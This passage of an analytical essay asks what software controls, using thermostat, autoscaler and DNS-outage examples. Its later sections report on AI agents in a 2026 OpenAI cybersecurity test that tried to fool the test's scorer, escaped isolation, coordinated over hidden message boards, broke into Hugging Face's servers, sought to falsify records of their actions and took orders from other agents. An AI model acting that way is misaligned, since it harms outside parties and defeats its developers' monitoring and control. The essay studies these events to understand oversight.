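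This is a good objection to anyone who stops at the new guess. *To Mix or Not To Mix?* describes a procedure in which a failed guess should lead to another hypothesis, which must also be tested. For example, if the man controls his food intake, he should eat less at dinner after a large lunch. The objection is weaker for most software, because we can usually quantify the variable and find the measurement that the program uses.

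### Why recovery isn't enough

A ball in a bowl does well on the early steps of Powers's test. If we keep nudging it, it stays much closer to the middle than it would on a flat table, so its stability factor is strongly negative when we use the flat table to calculate the expected movement. Disturbing a variable is therefore not enough to distinguish control from self-stability.

We can't carry out the last step on the ball, because it has no sensor to cover. The riderless bicycle is harder to classify. If we lock its steering, it stops recovering, which looks like blocking a controller's action. But we can't stop the lean from affecting the fork while leaving the fork free to turn, because the same forces do the jobs of both a sensor and a motor. On a bicycle with a separate tilt sensor and steering motor, we can hold the sensor level while the frame leans, and the motor won't correct the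 lean. I think the plain bicycle doesn't pass, though someone who counts a twist in the fork as sensing could reply that we just haven't found a way to block it.

Yin suggests two further differences between a pendulum and a thermostat. We can calculate the force that returns a pendulum to the middle from the size of its displacement alone. For a thermostat, we also need the setting on the dial, because a room at 63°F needs heat if the dial is at 65°F but not if it is at 60°F. The second difference is the source of the energy, since a pendulum returns to the middle using the energy of the push that displaced it, while a thermostat uses energy from gas to counter a cold draught.

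It is more useful to ask whether the energy for a correction comes from something other than the disturbance than to ask whether the device has its own power source. A toilet's float valve passes this test because flushing lowers the water and mains pressure restores it. The benchmark bicycle seems to fail because, in simulation, the disturbance supplied more than enough energy for the recovery.

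Yin adds that control systems have a high *loop gain*, which is roughly how much correction a system applies per unit of remaining error. Powers estimated a gain of at least 30 for most practised people, enough to cancel about 97 percent of a disturbance. But gain seems a poor test for control, because a steep bowl can hold a ball very tightly without controlling it, and a weak controller may cancel only half of a disturbance.

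### How much a controller has to sense

We can also test for sensing by measuring how much a system reduces uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on this:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

Here X is the state of the thing being controlled, and C is the controller's action. ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy, or uncertainty about the state, when the controller can sense the state before acting. ΔH_open is the largest reduction it could achieve without sensing. I(X; C) is the *mutual information* between X and C, the number of bits the action carries about the state. So each bit the controller gathers about the state can remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

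Suppose a dial is equally likely to point north, east, south or west, so its uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A program can turn the dial by any number of quarter-turns. Every turn is reversible, since no two starting positions end up at the same place. If the program turns the dial without sensing its position, all four positions remain equally likely, so ΔH_open is zero.

Now we give the program a sensor that reports only whether the dial is on the north-or-east side or the south-or-west side. This supplies one bit, so the remaining uncertainty is at least

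2 − 0 − 1 = 1 bit

The program can reach this limit by making a half-turn whenever the sensor reports south or west. This turns south into north and west into east, so the dial always ends up pointing north or east, with equal probability. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, it supplies only about 0.53 bits, and at least 1.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

A ball released from one of four places on the side of a bowl also starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. It ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, so the uncertainty falls to zero. The bowl can do this without sensing because its effect isn't reversible. Once the ball has settled, nobody can tell from it where it began. Here ΔH_open is 2 bits, so the bound allows I(X; C) to be zero.

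To turn the bound into a test, we rearrange it:

I(X; C) ≥ ΔH_closed − ΔH_open

If a program removes more uncertainty than it could by acting blindly, its actions must carry information about the state. To apply this test, we have to know which actions are available, what each one does, and how likely each starting state is. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd (2004) define the limit for blind action, ΔH_open, as the largest reduction for *any* set of starting probabilities, because sensing changes the probabilities that an action has to deal with. For example, suppose a lever moves the dial from east to north and leaves the other positions alone. If all four positions are equally likely, the lever reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.5. If a sensor has already narrowed the position to north or east, with each equally likely, the same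 lever removes a whole bit.

For the house, the state is the temperature the room would settle at without heating. Suppose it is equally likely to be 10°F, 25°F, 40°F or 55°F, depending on the weather. A timer that gives the same amount of heating every day raises all four temperatures by the same amount, so all 2 bits of uncertainty remain. A thermostat that brings the room to 65°F every day removes that uncertainty, so the amount of heating it gives must carry at least 2 bits of information about the weather. The thermostat gets this information indirectly, through the weather's effect on the room, while a controller with an outdoor thermometer gets it directly. We can't use the bound to tell which of the two we have.

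The bound also shows when a controller has to sense the system. If every available action doubles the gap between nearby values, the controller needs at least one bit of new information at each step just to stop the uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a simple equation that produces an erratic sequence of numbers, with a controller that made a small change to the equation whenever the sequence came near a target value. The sequence settled down after they switched the controller on at step 50, and became erratic again as soon as they switched it off at step 150.

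A bicycle rolling at a suitable speed is more like the ball, since it recovers from many different leans without a separate controller. Its recovery therefore doesn't show that anything on board is gathering information. At 2 metres a second, however, small leans grow by themselves, so anything that kept the bicycle upright would have to respond to them.

### Comparing goals with mechanisms

Even if we know that a program senses and corrects something, we may want to know whether it is pursuing a goal. Dennett's answer was to see whether treating it as a rational agent helps us predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by a goal that its actions serve. We watch a system and work out how probable its behaviour would be under each kind of description.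 If we start by giving the two kinds equal odds, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the behaviour averaged over a list of possible goals, and M_d is its probability averaged over a list of possible devices. For example, if the behaviour has a probability of 1 in 1,000 on the goal-based descriptions and 1 in 9,000 on the mechanical ones, there is a 90 percent chance that the system is an agent.

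Orseau and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons, where a yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right. In the mechanical descriptions, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it. That still allows about 100 trillion rules, including one that makes it follow walls. In the goal-based descriptions, the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons and usually takes one of the best steps toward it. The experiments showed that some paths are better explained by treating the triangle as a device, and others by treating it as an agent. A system can change its goal partway and still count as an agent, provided it doesn't do so often.

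An agent needn't take the best step every time, so the method could also be used to measure how goal-directed something is. A triangle that takes a best step toward the red balloon in 90 moves out of 100 is more plausibly pursuing it than one that does so in 40. This is harder to measure for a language-model agent arranging a trip, because somebody would have to work out the best next step at each point, and people may not agree on what it is.

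A falling stone counts as a device because Newton's laws explain why it falls along a parabola, while saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. The bicycle seems similar. The equations of motion predict how fast its wobble dies away and which way it ends up heading, and "it wants to be upright" predicts neither.

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. One way to weight the descriptions is to halve the weight for each extra bit of length. If both predict the behaviour equally well and the goal-based one is two bits longer, it gets a quarter of the other's weight, and the chance that the thermostat is an agent is 20 percent. If it is two bits shorter, the chance is 80 percent. Whether a thermostat is an agent could then depend on the language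 in which we write the descriptions.

The method gives a clearer answer for AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the program that proposes a move from the current position. The network can play Go at a high level without searching ahead. Its mechanical description is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but its goal can be described simply as wanting to win. Orseau and colleagues therefore think a goal-based explanation can suit even a purely reactive program. This doesn't establish that the network wants anything in a richer sense, since the calculation compares only how simple the descriptions are and how well they fit.

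The result also depends on which descriptions we include. If the triangle heads for an empty corner every time, but our list of goals contains only balloons, the calculation may favour describing it as a device. If we allow any computer program as a mechanical description, the goal-based description can be better only by about the length of a planner that works out how to reach the goal, because we can always include that planner in the mechanism.

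### Changing what actions do

Another test of goal-directedness is to change the effects of a system's actions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' (2023) definition of agents as systems that would act differently if they knew their decisions affected the world differently. The idea is that a system with a goal chooses an action for what it will achieve, so the system should choose a different action if the first would no longer achieve the goal.

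Suppose a thermostat runs both a furnace and an air conditioner, and we swap the wires. When the room gets cold, the thermostat sends its usual signal, but the air conditioner comes on and the room gets colder. An ordinary thermostat keeps sending the same signal, so it fails the test, even though it regulated the temperature well before the swap. Bennett similarly objects that a thermostat has only a fixed mechanism behind its behaviour. The bicycle also fails, because its fork would steer into a lean even if doing so no longer brought the wheels back underneath.

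Ashby's homeostat does better because it can recover from a reversed connection. But it finds its new settings at random, so it's hard to argue that it acts on knowledge of what those settings do.

We can often test a language-model agent by changing the facts and telling it about the change. Suppose an online shop's "Buy" button now only saves an item to a wish list, and a notice on the page explains this. An agent told to buy a kettle should look for another button. If it does, but uses "Buy" when told to save a kettle for later, we have better evidence that its choice depends on what the button does. If it avoids the button in both cases, it may just be reacting to the notice.

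The main difficulty is the phrase "if they knew". We can't tell a thermostat anything, so it may seem unfair to fail it for not responding to information it couldn't receive. We could instead let a system gain experience of the change, but then we may be testing the system together with its training process. For example, a chess program that learned one set of rules may play badly when we change how the knight moves, and play well again only after we retrain it.

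### Changing the target

The simplest test on a thermostat is to turn the dial. If we turn it from 65°F to 62°F, the room should settle near 62°F, and the thermostat should now resist disturbances that move the room away from that temperature. When Powers asked people to hold a bar of light somewhere other than the centre, they kept it there as steadily as before. He hadn't specified the position, so neither he nor the equipment could have supplied the reference value.

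Settling in a new place isn't enough to show control, though, since a ball in a bowl does that in a steady breeze. The breeze acts on the ball directly, but turning a thermostat's dial changes the room's temperature only by changing what the furnace does. If we switch off the furnace, turning the dial has no effect on the room's temperature.

We can test an AI agent by changing the goal in its instructions. If the traveller now wants to reach Lyon by six instead of noon, the agent should start considering afternoon trains. We should also try rewording the original goal without changing its meaning. An agent that switches trains because of the new wording isn't following the deadline.

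If the target doesn't change, we learn less. Yin stresses that an animal's reference values are internal, so an experimenter can influence them only indirectly, for example by depriving the animal of food. A thermostat with a disconnected dial may keep the room at its old setting. Likewise, an agent that ignores a new instruction may have no goal, or it may be pursuing a goal that the instruction didn't change. To find out which, we would have to go back to disturbing whatever it seems to be keeping constant or trying to achieve.

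### Choosing the variable and the boundary

Each of these tests applies to a particular variable and a particular system, so people who choose different ones can get different results. In another of Powers's experiments, people held some other feature of the display constant, such as the difference in height between two bars. Both bars wandered up and down together. Someone who tested each bar separately could conclude that the person controlled neither, though the person was controlling the difference precisely. Powers counted 16 features of that display that a person could control, but only one at a time, since the stick could move in only one direction or its opposite.

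Two variables that usually move together are easy to confuse, such as the temperature of a room and the temperature at the thermostat's sensor. A good test needs a disturbance that affects the two differently, such as a candle held near the sensor.

The size and speed of the disturbance also affect the test result. Yin points out that in a hurricane, a pigeon may be hard to distinguish from a rock of similar mass, but this doesn't mean that pigeons can't control their flight. When it is −25°F outside, our furnace runs continuously and the room temperature follows the weather. Someone who tested the house only in such weather would conclude that the thermostat controlled nothing. We should therefore report the range of disturbances we tested along with the result.

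We also have to decide where the system ends. *The Study of Living Control Systems* draws the boundary of an organism's control system around its nervous system, so the organism's muscles count as part of the environment. Tired muscles affect movement in much the same way as a heavy load, and the nervous system has to compensate for both.

We can miss a controller if we draw the system's boundary in the wrong place. Powers complains that engineers' diagrams of a person steering a gunsight or an aircraft often put the comparison between actual and desired positions on the display. The person then looks like a device that turns errors into movements. But the comparison happens in the person, who can decide to hold the pointer an inch above the mark. An experimenter who assumes that the mark is the target will record this as an error. Similarly, if we draw the boundary around only the switch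 in a thermostat, "too cold" goes in and "furnace on" comes out. We have to include the sensor and the dial to find the reference value.

Widening the boundary of the system being tested can lead us to credit a machine with control that depends on a person. A timer fails Powers's test for room temperature, but the timer and the woman who adjusts it every evening pass it together. The best way to tell what the timer contributes is to test the pair, and then test the timer during a week when she is away. With software, this means checking whether an engineer, a user or another program is making some of the corrections. Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs, which is reasonable in a grid world but harder to arrange when several programs share the same data.

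### What a pass can establish

The tests give evidence for different claims, so a system can pass some and fail others without any contradiction:

| Test | Thermostat | Riderless bicycle | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturb a variable, then block sensing or action | Passes for the temperature at its sensor | Recovers, but has no separate sensing to block | Regulation of that variable |
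| Compare the reduction in uncertainty with the best blind action | Its heating must carry information about the weather | Needs no separate sensing while self-stable | Sensing of some kind |
| Compare goal-based and mechanical explanations | Roughly a tie | Better explained as a device | Goal-directedness, relative to the descriptions compared |
| Change what actions do | Fails | Fails | Choosing actions for their effects |
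| Change the target | Passes | Has no target to change | A reference value or goal that guides behaviour |

The most convincing evidence that a program regulates a variable is three results together: it holds the variable steady against several kinds of disturbance, stops doing so when it can't sense the variable, and follows a change of target. For goal-directedness, changing the effects of actions seems more informative than comparing descriptions, because it depends less on which goals and mechanisms we thought to list.

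None of these tests can establish authority. A thermostat behind a locked cover gives the same results as one that anybody can take off the wall. A program that passes every test in the table may still stop as soon as its user tells it to, and a fire alarm that nobody can silence may not regulate anything.

The tests do not settle whether a program has free will. The test of changing what a program's actions do comes closest, because causal control in List's sense also depends on which of a system's internal states make a difference to its behaviour. But two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a deterministic program has alternatives to choose from, or whether a system must feel something before it can want anything.

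## The tests applied to an autoscaler, a failed DNS system and AI agents

To find out what server software controls, we have to ask which variable it keeps near a set value, which disturbances it corrects for, what control loop it uses and within what limits it works. Tests for regulation and goal-directedness leave out authority, so we also have to ask who can change the software's goal and who can override it in time.

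### An autoscaler

For an autoscaler, one formula answers several of these questions. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, part of the manual for a widely used system that runs programs across many servers, gives it as

copies wanted = ⌈ current copies × measured load ÷ target load ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The load is often average processor use, as a percentage of the processing power that each copy has requested. By default, the autoscaler reads the load every 15 seconds, works out the formula, and adds or removes copies.

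Suppose four copies are each 90 percent busy and the target is 60 percent. The formula gives 4 × 90 ÷ 60 = 6, so the autoscaler adds two copies. The same work spread over six copies keeps each one 60 percent busy. The formula is a very simple model of the service because it assumes that the total work stays the same and spreads evenly. If that assumption is slightly wrong, the error will show up in the next reading.

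The autoscaler ignores small errors, like the thermostat that lets a room drift between 64°F and 66°F. The default tolerance is 10 percent, so with a target of 60 percent it does nothing while the load is between 54 and 66 percent. It also adds copies faster than it removes them. Before removing any, it uses the highest number of copies that the formula gave in the last five minutes, so a brief lull in traffic doesn't shut down copies that the service will need again a minute later.

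The autoscaler passes the three tests that together give the best evidence of regulation. If we send the service more traffic, the load rises and then returns to about 60 percent. If we remove the setting the autoscaler needs to calculate processor use, it takes no action based on that measurement, and the load follows the traffic. If we lower the target from 60 to 45 percent while six copies are running at 60 percent, the autoscaler adds two more, and the load on each falls to 45 percent.

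When only some readings are missing, the autoscaler assumes cautious values for them. Suppose three of the four copies report 90 percent and the fourth reports nothing. Based on the three readings, the autoscaler would add copies, so it counts the fourth as idle. The average is then 67.5 percent, and the formula gives five copies instead of six. If the autoscaler were going to remove copies, it would count the fourth as running exactly at the target.

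The autoscaler regulates an average, which can hide a problem. Each copy might contain a web program and a smaller program that keeps logs. If the same amount of processing power is reserved for each, and the web program is at 100 percent while the other is at 20, the average is 60 percent. The autoscaler does nothing, although users are waiting. The thermostat in the living room had the same limitation when somebody was cold in the study. Engineers can fix the autoscaler by setting it to track only the web program.

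The autoscaler fails the test of whether a system adapts when the effects of its actions change. Suppose a team sets it to respond to the number of requests waiting at each copy, and a slow database is causing the wait. Each new copy sends the database more queries and slows it further, so more requests wait and the autoscaler adds still more copies. It never tries removing copies, because its formula is based on the assumption that more copies mean less waiting.

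It would stop only at the maximum number of copies, which an engineer sets. That maximum can also make the autoscaler fail when everything else works. Suppose traffic grows until the service needs 14 copies to stay at 60 percent, but the maximum is 10. Each copy runs at 14 × 60 ÷ 10 = 84 percent. The autoscaler keeps taking readings, and the formula gives 14 every 15 seconds, but the number of copies stays at 10. If traffic rises by another tenth, the load rises to about 92 percent. The loop still works, but the autoscaler has lost control of the load because it lacks requisite variety.

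If the company chose that maximum to limit its bill, it still controls the bill.

An engineer can override the autoscaler by changing its target or limits, preventing it from removing copies, or deleting it with one command. She can also set the number of copies to zero, which suspends the autoscaler until somebody sets another number. But if she sets the number to four while the formula gives six, the autoscaler will soon change it to six. She can still overrule it, but she has to do so by changing its settings. Kubernetes therefore recommends removing any fixed number of copies from the service's configuration file, since the number could otherwise jump back and forth whenever somebody applies the file.

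She has time to raise the maximum during a busy afternoon. But if a burst of traffic overwhelms the service in ten seconds, neither she nor a program that checks every 15 seconds is likely to prevent the damage.

### A record that software emptied and could not refill

To connect to an online service by name, a program first looks up the service's address in the Domain Name System (DNS). In October 2025, automation at Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, emptied the DNS record for DynamoDB, a database service that many other services depend on. The automation could not repair the record.

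In the DNS system described in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the planner monitored the machines that distribute incoming traffic, and regularly wrote a new plan listing which of these machines each domain name should point to. Three other programs, called enactors, ran independently in separate locations, and each checked for new plans and applied them to the DNS records. The system therefore kept the records pointing to working machines as hardware failed and capacity changed.

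On the night of 19 October, the following happened:

1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, and then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile, the planner wrote many newer plans, and a second enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first enactor reached DynamoDB's record for Northern Virginia and wrote its old plan over the newer one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was out of date.
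4. The second enactor then deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied. One of these was the old plan that was now in force.
5. The record lost all its addresses. With the active plan missing, the system was in an inconsistent state, and no enactor could apply any later plan.

Starting at 11:48 p.m., programs that used the name could not connect to DynamoDB. Engineers traced the failure to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and had restored the records by 2:25 a.m.

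The DNS system most clearly failed to meet one of the four requirements that Chin and colleagues give for being in control, a working control loop. Sensing failed first, because the enactor acted on an old reading, and this emptied the record. Then action failed, because the enactors couldn't apply any new plan, so the record stayed empty. The system couldn't correct its error, whereas an ordinary thermostat that overheats a room can do so at the next reading.

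The automation also lacked requisite variety, since it had no usable response to the loss of its active plan. This explanation is less informative, because the right response was to apply a new plan, which the enactors were built to do. Goal alignment is a weaker explanation, because the clean-up routine did what its designers intended when it deleted an old plan, and it would have done no harm if it had run a little earlier. Goal-setting did not fail, since AWS's goal that the name should lead to its machines never changed.

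The engineers had formal authority over the automation throughout. But connections failed immediately, so they had effective authority only over how long the outage lasted. The outage also hindered their response by disabling some of AWS's own tools, and repairing these helped make further recovery possible.

Later that morning, a different control loop caused trouble while working more or less as designed. Automatic health checks, which remove faulty machines from service, began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived. Some healthy machines failed the checks, went out of service, and came back when they passed the next check. As the checks became overloaded, the automation took whole groups of machines out of service. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the automatic removals, which let the healthy machines return and left the service working better for the next few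 hours.

AWS's explanation doesn't mention what any program wanted, and adding that wouldn't make it more complete. People lost control of the service for several hours without any machine gaining it. AWS still had authority over the software itself, and afterwards it switched off the planner and enactors worldwide until it could fix them.

### Where control sits inside an AI agent

It's harder to say what an AI agent controls because the agent has two very different parts, a language model and an ordinary program that runs it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls the boundary between them the *Cartesian cut*. The name refers to Descartes' division between mind and body, but the paper uses it to describe a way of building software and makes no claim about minds.

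The model produces text. The program around it, called the *runtime*, assembles the model's input, carries out any actions the text specifies, and adds the results to the next input. The runtime also holds the permissions, stores the memory, and applies rules about when to retry and stop.

Suppose the traveller going to Lyon has told her agent to spend at most €100, and the runtime enforces this limit. If the model requests a seat for €140, the runtime refuses and returns an error message, and the model looks for something cheaper. Getting her a seat within her budget takes both parts, because the runtime can't find a train by itself and the model can't buy anything without the runtime.

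*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* distinguishes *exogenous* control, which happens outside the model, from *endogenous* control, which happens inside it. We can often tell them apart by changing one part and keeping the other. For example, if the runtime stops the agent after 50 steps, we could remove that rule and see whether the agent still stops when it has bought the ticket. If it does, the model also has some control over stopping.

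The paper also warns that small changes in how the runtime presents information can alter an agent's behaviour, even when the task stays the same. A test result therefore applies to a model with a particular runtime, not to the model alone. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into the computer systems around it during a cybersecurity test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT.

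However, the boundary between the model and the runtime is moving. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding them for completing tasks that take many steps and several tools. A model trained this way can learn which tool to use, how to recover from an error and when to stop, which engineers once wrote into the runtime as rules. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this shift will continue unless people resist it, because it makes agents more reliable over long tasks. But it also leaves people with fewer places outside the model where they can inspect or block a decision, and the model may learn to exploit gaps in the runtime's checks. The paper bases its forecast on how developers build agents and reports no experiment of its own to support it.

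Keeping control outside the model also has limits. Even if a system can only give advice, people may simply follow it, as the child-welfare caseworkers were tempted to do.

### What happened in July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in environments that OpenAI had built to isolate them from the internet and from one another. OpenAI and outside investigators both published accounts on 26 August. The outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

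OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit known flaws in software. Some of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

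The agents attacked another company mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers. But they had read a published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, and they wanted to get around that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It disclosed the attack three days later without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

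The investigation was independent but limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They had to read most of this material with AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, and they couldn't run the main model themselves. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the company's safeguards and response from the investigation, so we have mainly OpenAI's own account of those.

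### What the agents controlled

For part of three days, the agents could run commands on some of Hugging Face's servers, but they had no right to do so. They therefore had only the practical half of authority over those servers.

It is less clear that the agents regulated anything. On 5 July, OpenAI unintentionally ran something like a disturbance test when it took a compromised internal service offline, which erased an earlier message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. But the agents in the July attack were new runs, not the ones that had lost the earlier board. According to OpenAI's technical report, their model had been in training while agents were using the earlier board, so it may have learned to look for one. The episode is therefore better evidence of a tendency in the model than of a single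 system holding something constant.

There is stronger evidence that the agents chose actions for their expected effects. They had answers that would have passed, but they kept looking for a way to make those answers appear legitimate because they expected the scorer to reject them. Their behaviour depended on what they expected the scorer to do rather than what it actually did. The autoscaler with the slow database shows no such dependence.

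The agents did not control the scorer itself. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents never achieved a general way to fool it in the period the investigation covered. The agents also did not control how long they ran. Early on 12 July, many of the runs ended at about the same time, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and the attack slowed sharply.

The agents also may not count as one controller. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, and others passed work on in turn. But some agents ignored requests to pause and interfered with other agents' work. Chin and colleagues' definition allows a group to be an entity that sets goals, but this group was badly coordinated and had existed for only a few days.

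### What OpenAI had stopped controlling

OpenAI had lost control of whether its agents could communicate with one another and reach the internet. Later, it lost exclusive control of some of its research systems when agents gained administrator access to a cluster of its machines. That supports Stuart Russell's remark that the company had lost control of part of its computing infrastructure. OpenAI could still stop the agents. After the alert on 19 July, it shut down the running tests and began to block the evaluation altogether.

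The control loop failed mostly at sensing and deciding. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI tested the monitoring after it knew what to look for.

In late May, an internal team had also seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a run of the same cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that stopping the run was not required. Stopping it would not by itself have prevented the July attack, which came from later runs, but it might have led to a closer look. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing several warnings and failing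 to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it should have responded faster to some early signals.

AWS's engineers started work on the outage immediately, but its automation could not act on the DNS record. OpenAI, by contrast, could have ended the runs at any time but didn't know that it needed to. A better stop button would have helped neither company much. OpenAI's new procedures address the right part of the problem. After an alert of the highest severity, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would be too slow for the pipeline that bursts in two seconds, but it could have been fast enough for the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted for days.

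### Whether any of this depends on a will

Most of these answers would be the same even if the agents wanted nothing. If an ordinary computer worm had spread through the same servers, Hugging Face would still have lost exclusive control of them, and OpenAI would still have failed to notice where the worm came from.

Having wants, which is the weakest sense of having a will, matters more for explaining what the agents did next. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped to investigate the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This makes sense if we understand wants functionally, since the agents' behaviour fits an aim of passing the test much better than an aim of doing damage. Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title as the full investigation, adds that the agents tried to falsify records of their actions but only rarely seemed to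 be trying to deceive people. They were usually trying to deceive the automatic scorer. None of this shows that the agents felt anything.

The agents also wrote about commitments. Some agreed to wait while another agent prepared the next step, and then waited. Whether they formed intentions depends on whether an intention has to be more than text that shapes later actions. Their written reasoning is useful but inconclusive evidence. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that a model's stated reasons don't always match what produced its behaviour.

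Whether the agents set any goals of their own is the question that does depend on a will. OpenAI set the goal of passing the test, and fooling the scorer was a subgoal. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One wrote that it had "diverged" from its original task into work for the group. This looks like replacing an assigned goal with another one.

There are good reasons to doubt that the agents chose it. Many of those that took risks already expected to fail, so they had little to lose, and a general method of cheating might have helped them all. OpenAI believes the agents learned to cooperate in other training, in which it had deliberately let agents work together. Agents also adopted goals that other agents posted. One paused after noting that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, then resumed when another agent wrote "GO" and set a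 six-minute deadline. It dropped its objection so easily that it seems to have been taking orders rather than setting goals.

Others refused. Some left the message board because they judged the attack unethical, and one acted to stop the transfer of private data. These refusals might show only that the agents gave more weight to limits people had trained into them. But people's values also come partly from their upbringing, so the training doesn't settle whether the refusals were the agents' own choices. Whether the agents had free will would not change which servers they reached or when anyone noticed.

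### Five cases compared

The AI agent is a borderline case on two tests. It counts as capable of regulation because it could do the autoscaler's job with the same readings and permissions, though probably more slowly and at greater cost. Whether it meets the guidance test is disputed because philosophers disagree about whether software has actions of its own to guide.

It is disputed whether three of the machines have authority. A thermostat starts and stops a furnace, and an autoscaler starts and stops copies of a service, both with somebody's permission. They have a little delegated authority if permission is enough to give a machine standing, but none if only people and institutions can have standing. The same question arises for an AI agent that can cancel bookings or shut down programs. The human operator is like the woman beside the pipeline's stop button.

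| | Regulation | Guidance | Goal-setting | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riderless bicycle | Disputed: it recovers, but has no separate controller | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, at its own sensor | No | No; disputed if it learns its own target | Disputed: delegated at most |
| Autoscaler | Yes, between its minimum and maximum | No | No | Disputed: delegated at most |
| AI agent | Yes, with suitable readings and permissions | Disputed | Subgoals: yes. Final goals: disputed | Disputed: delegated at most |
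| Human operator | Yes, if she can sense and respond in time | Yes | Yes, though her employer may set the task | Formal: yes. Effective: only if she can act in time |
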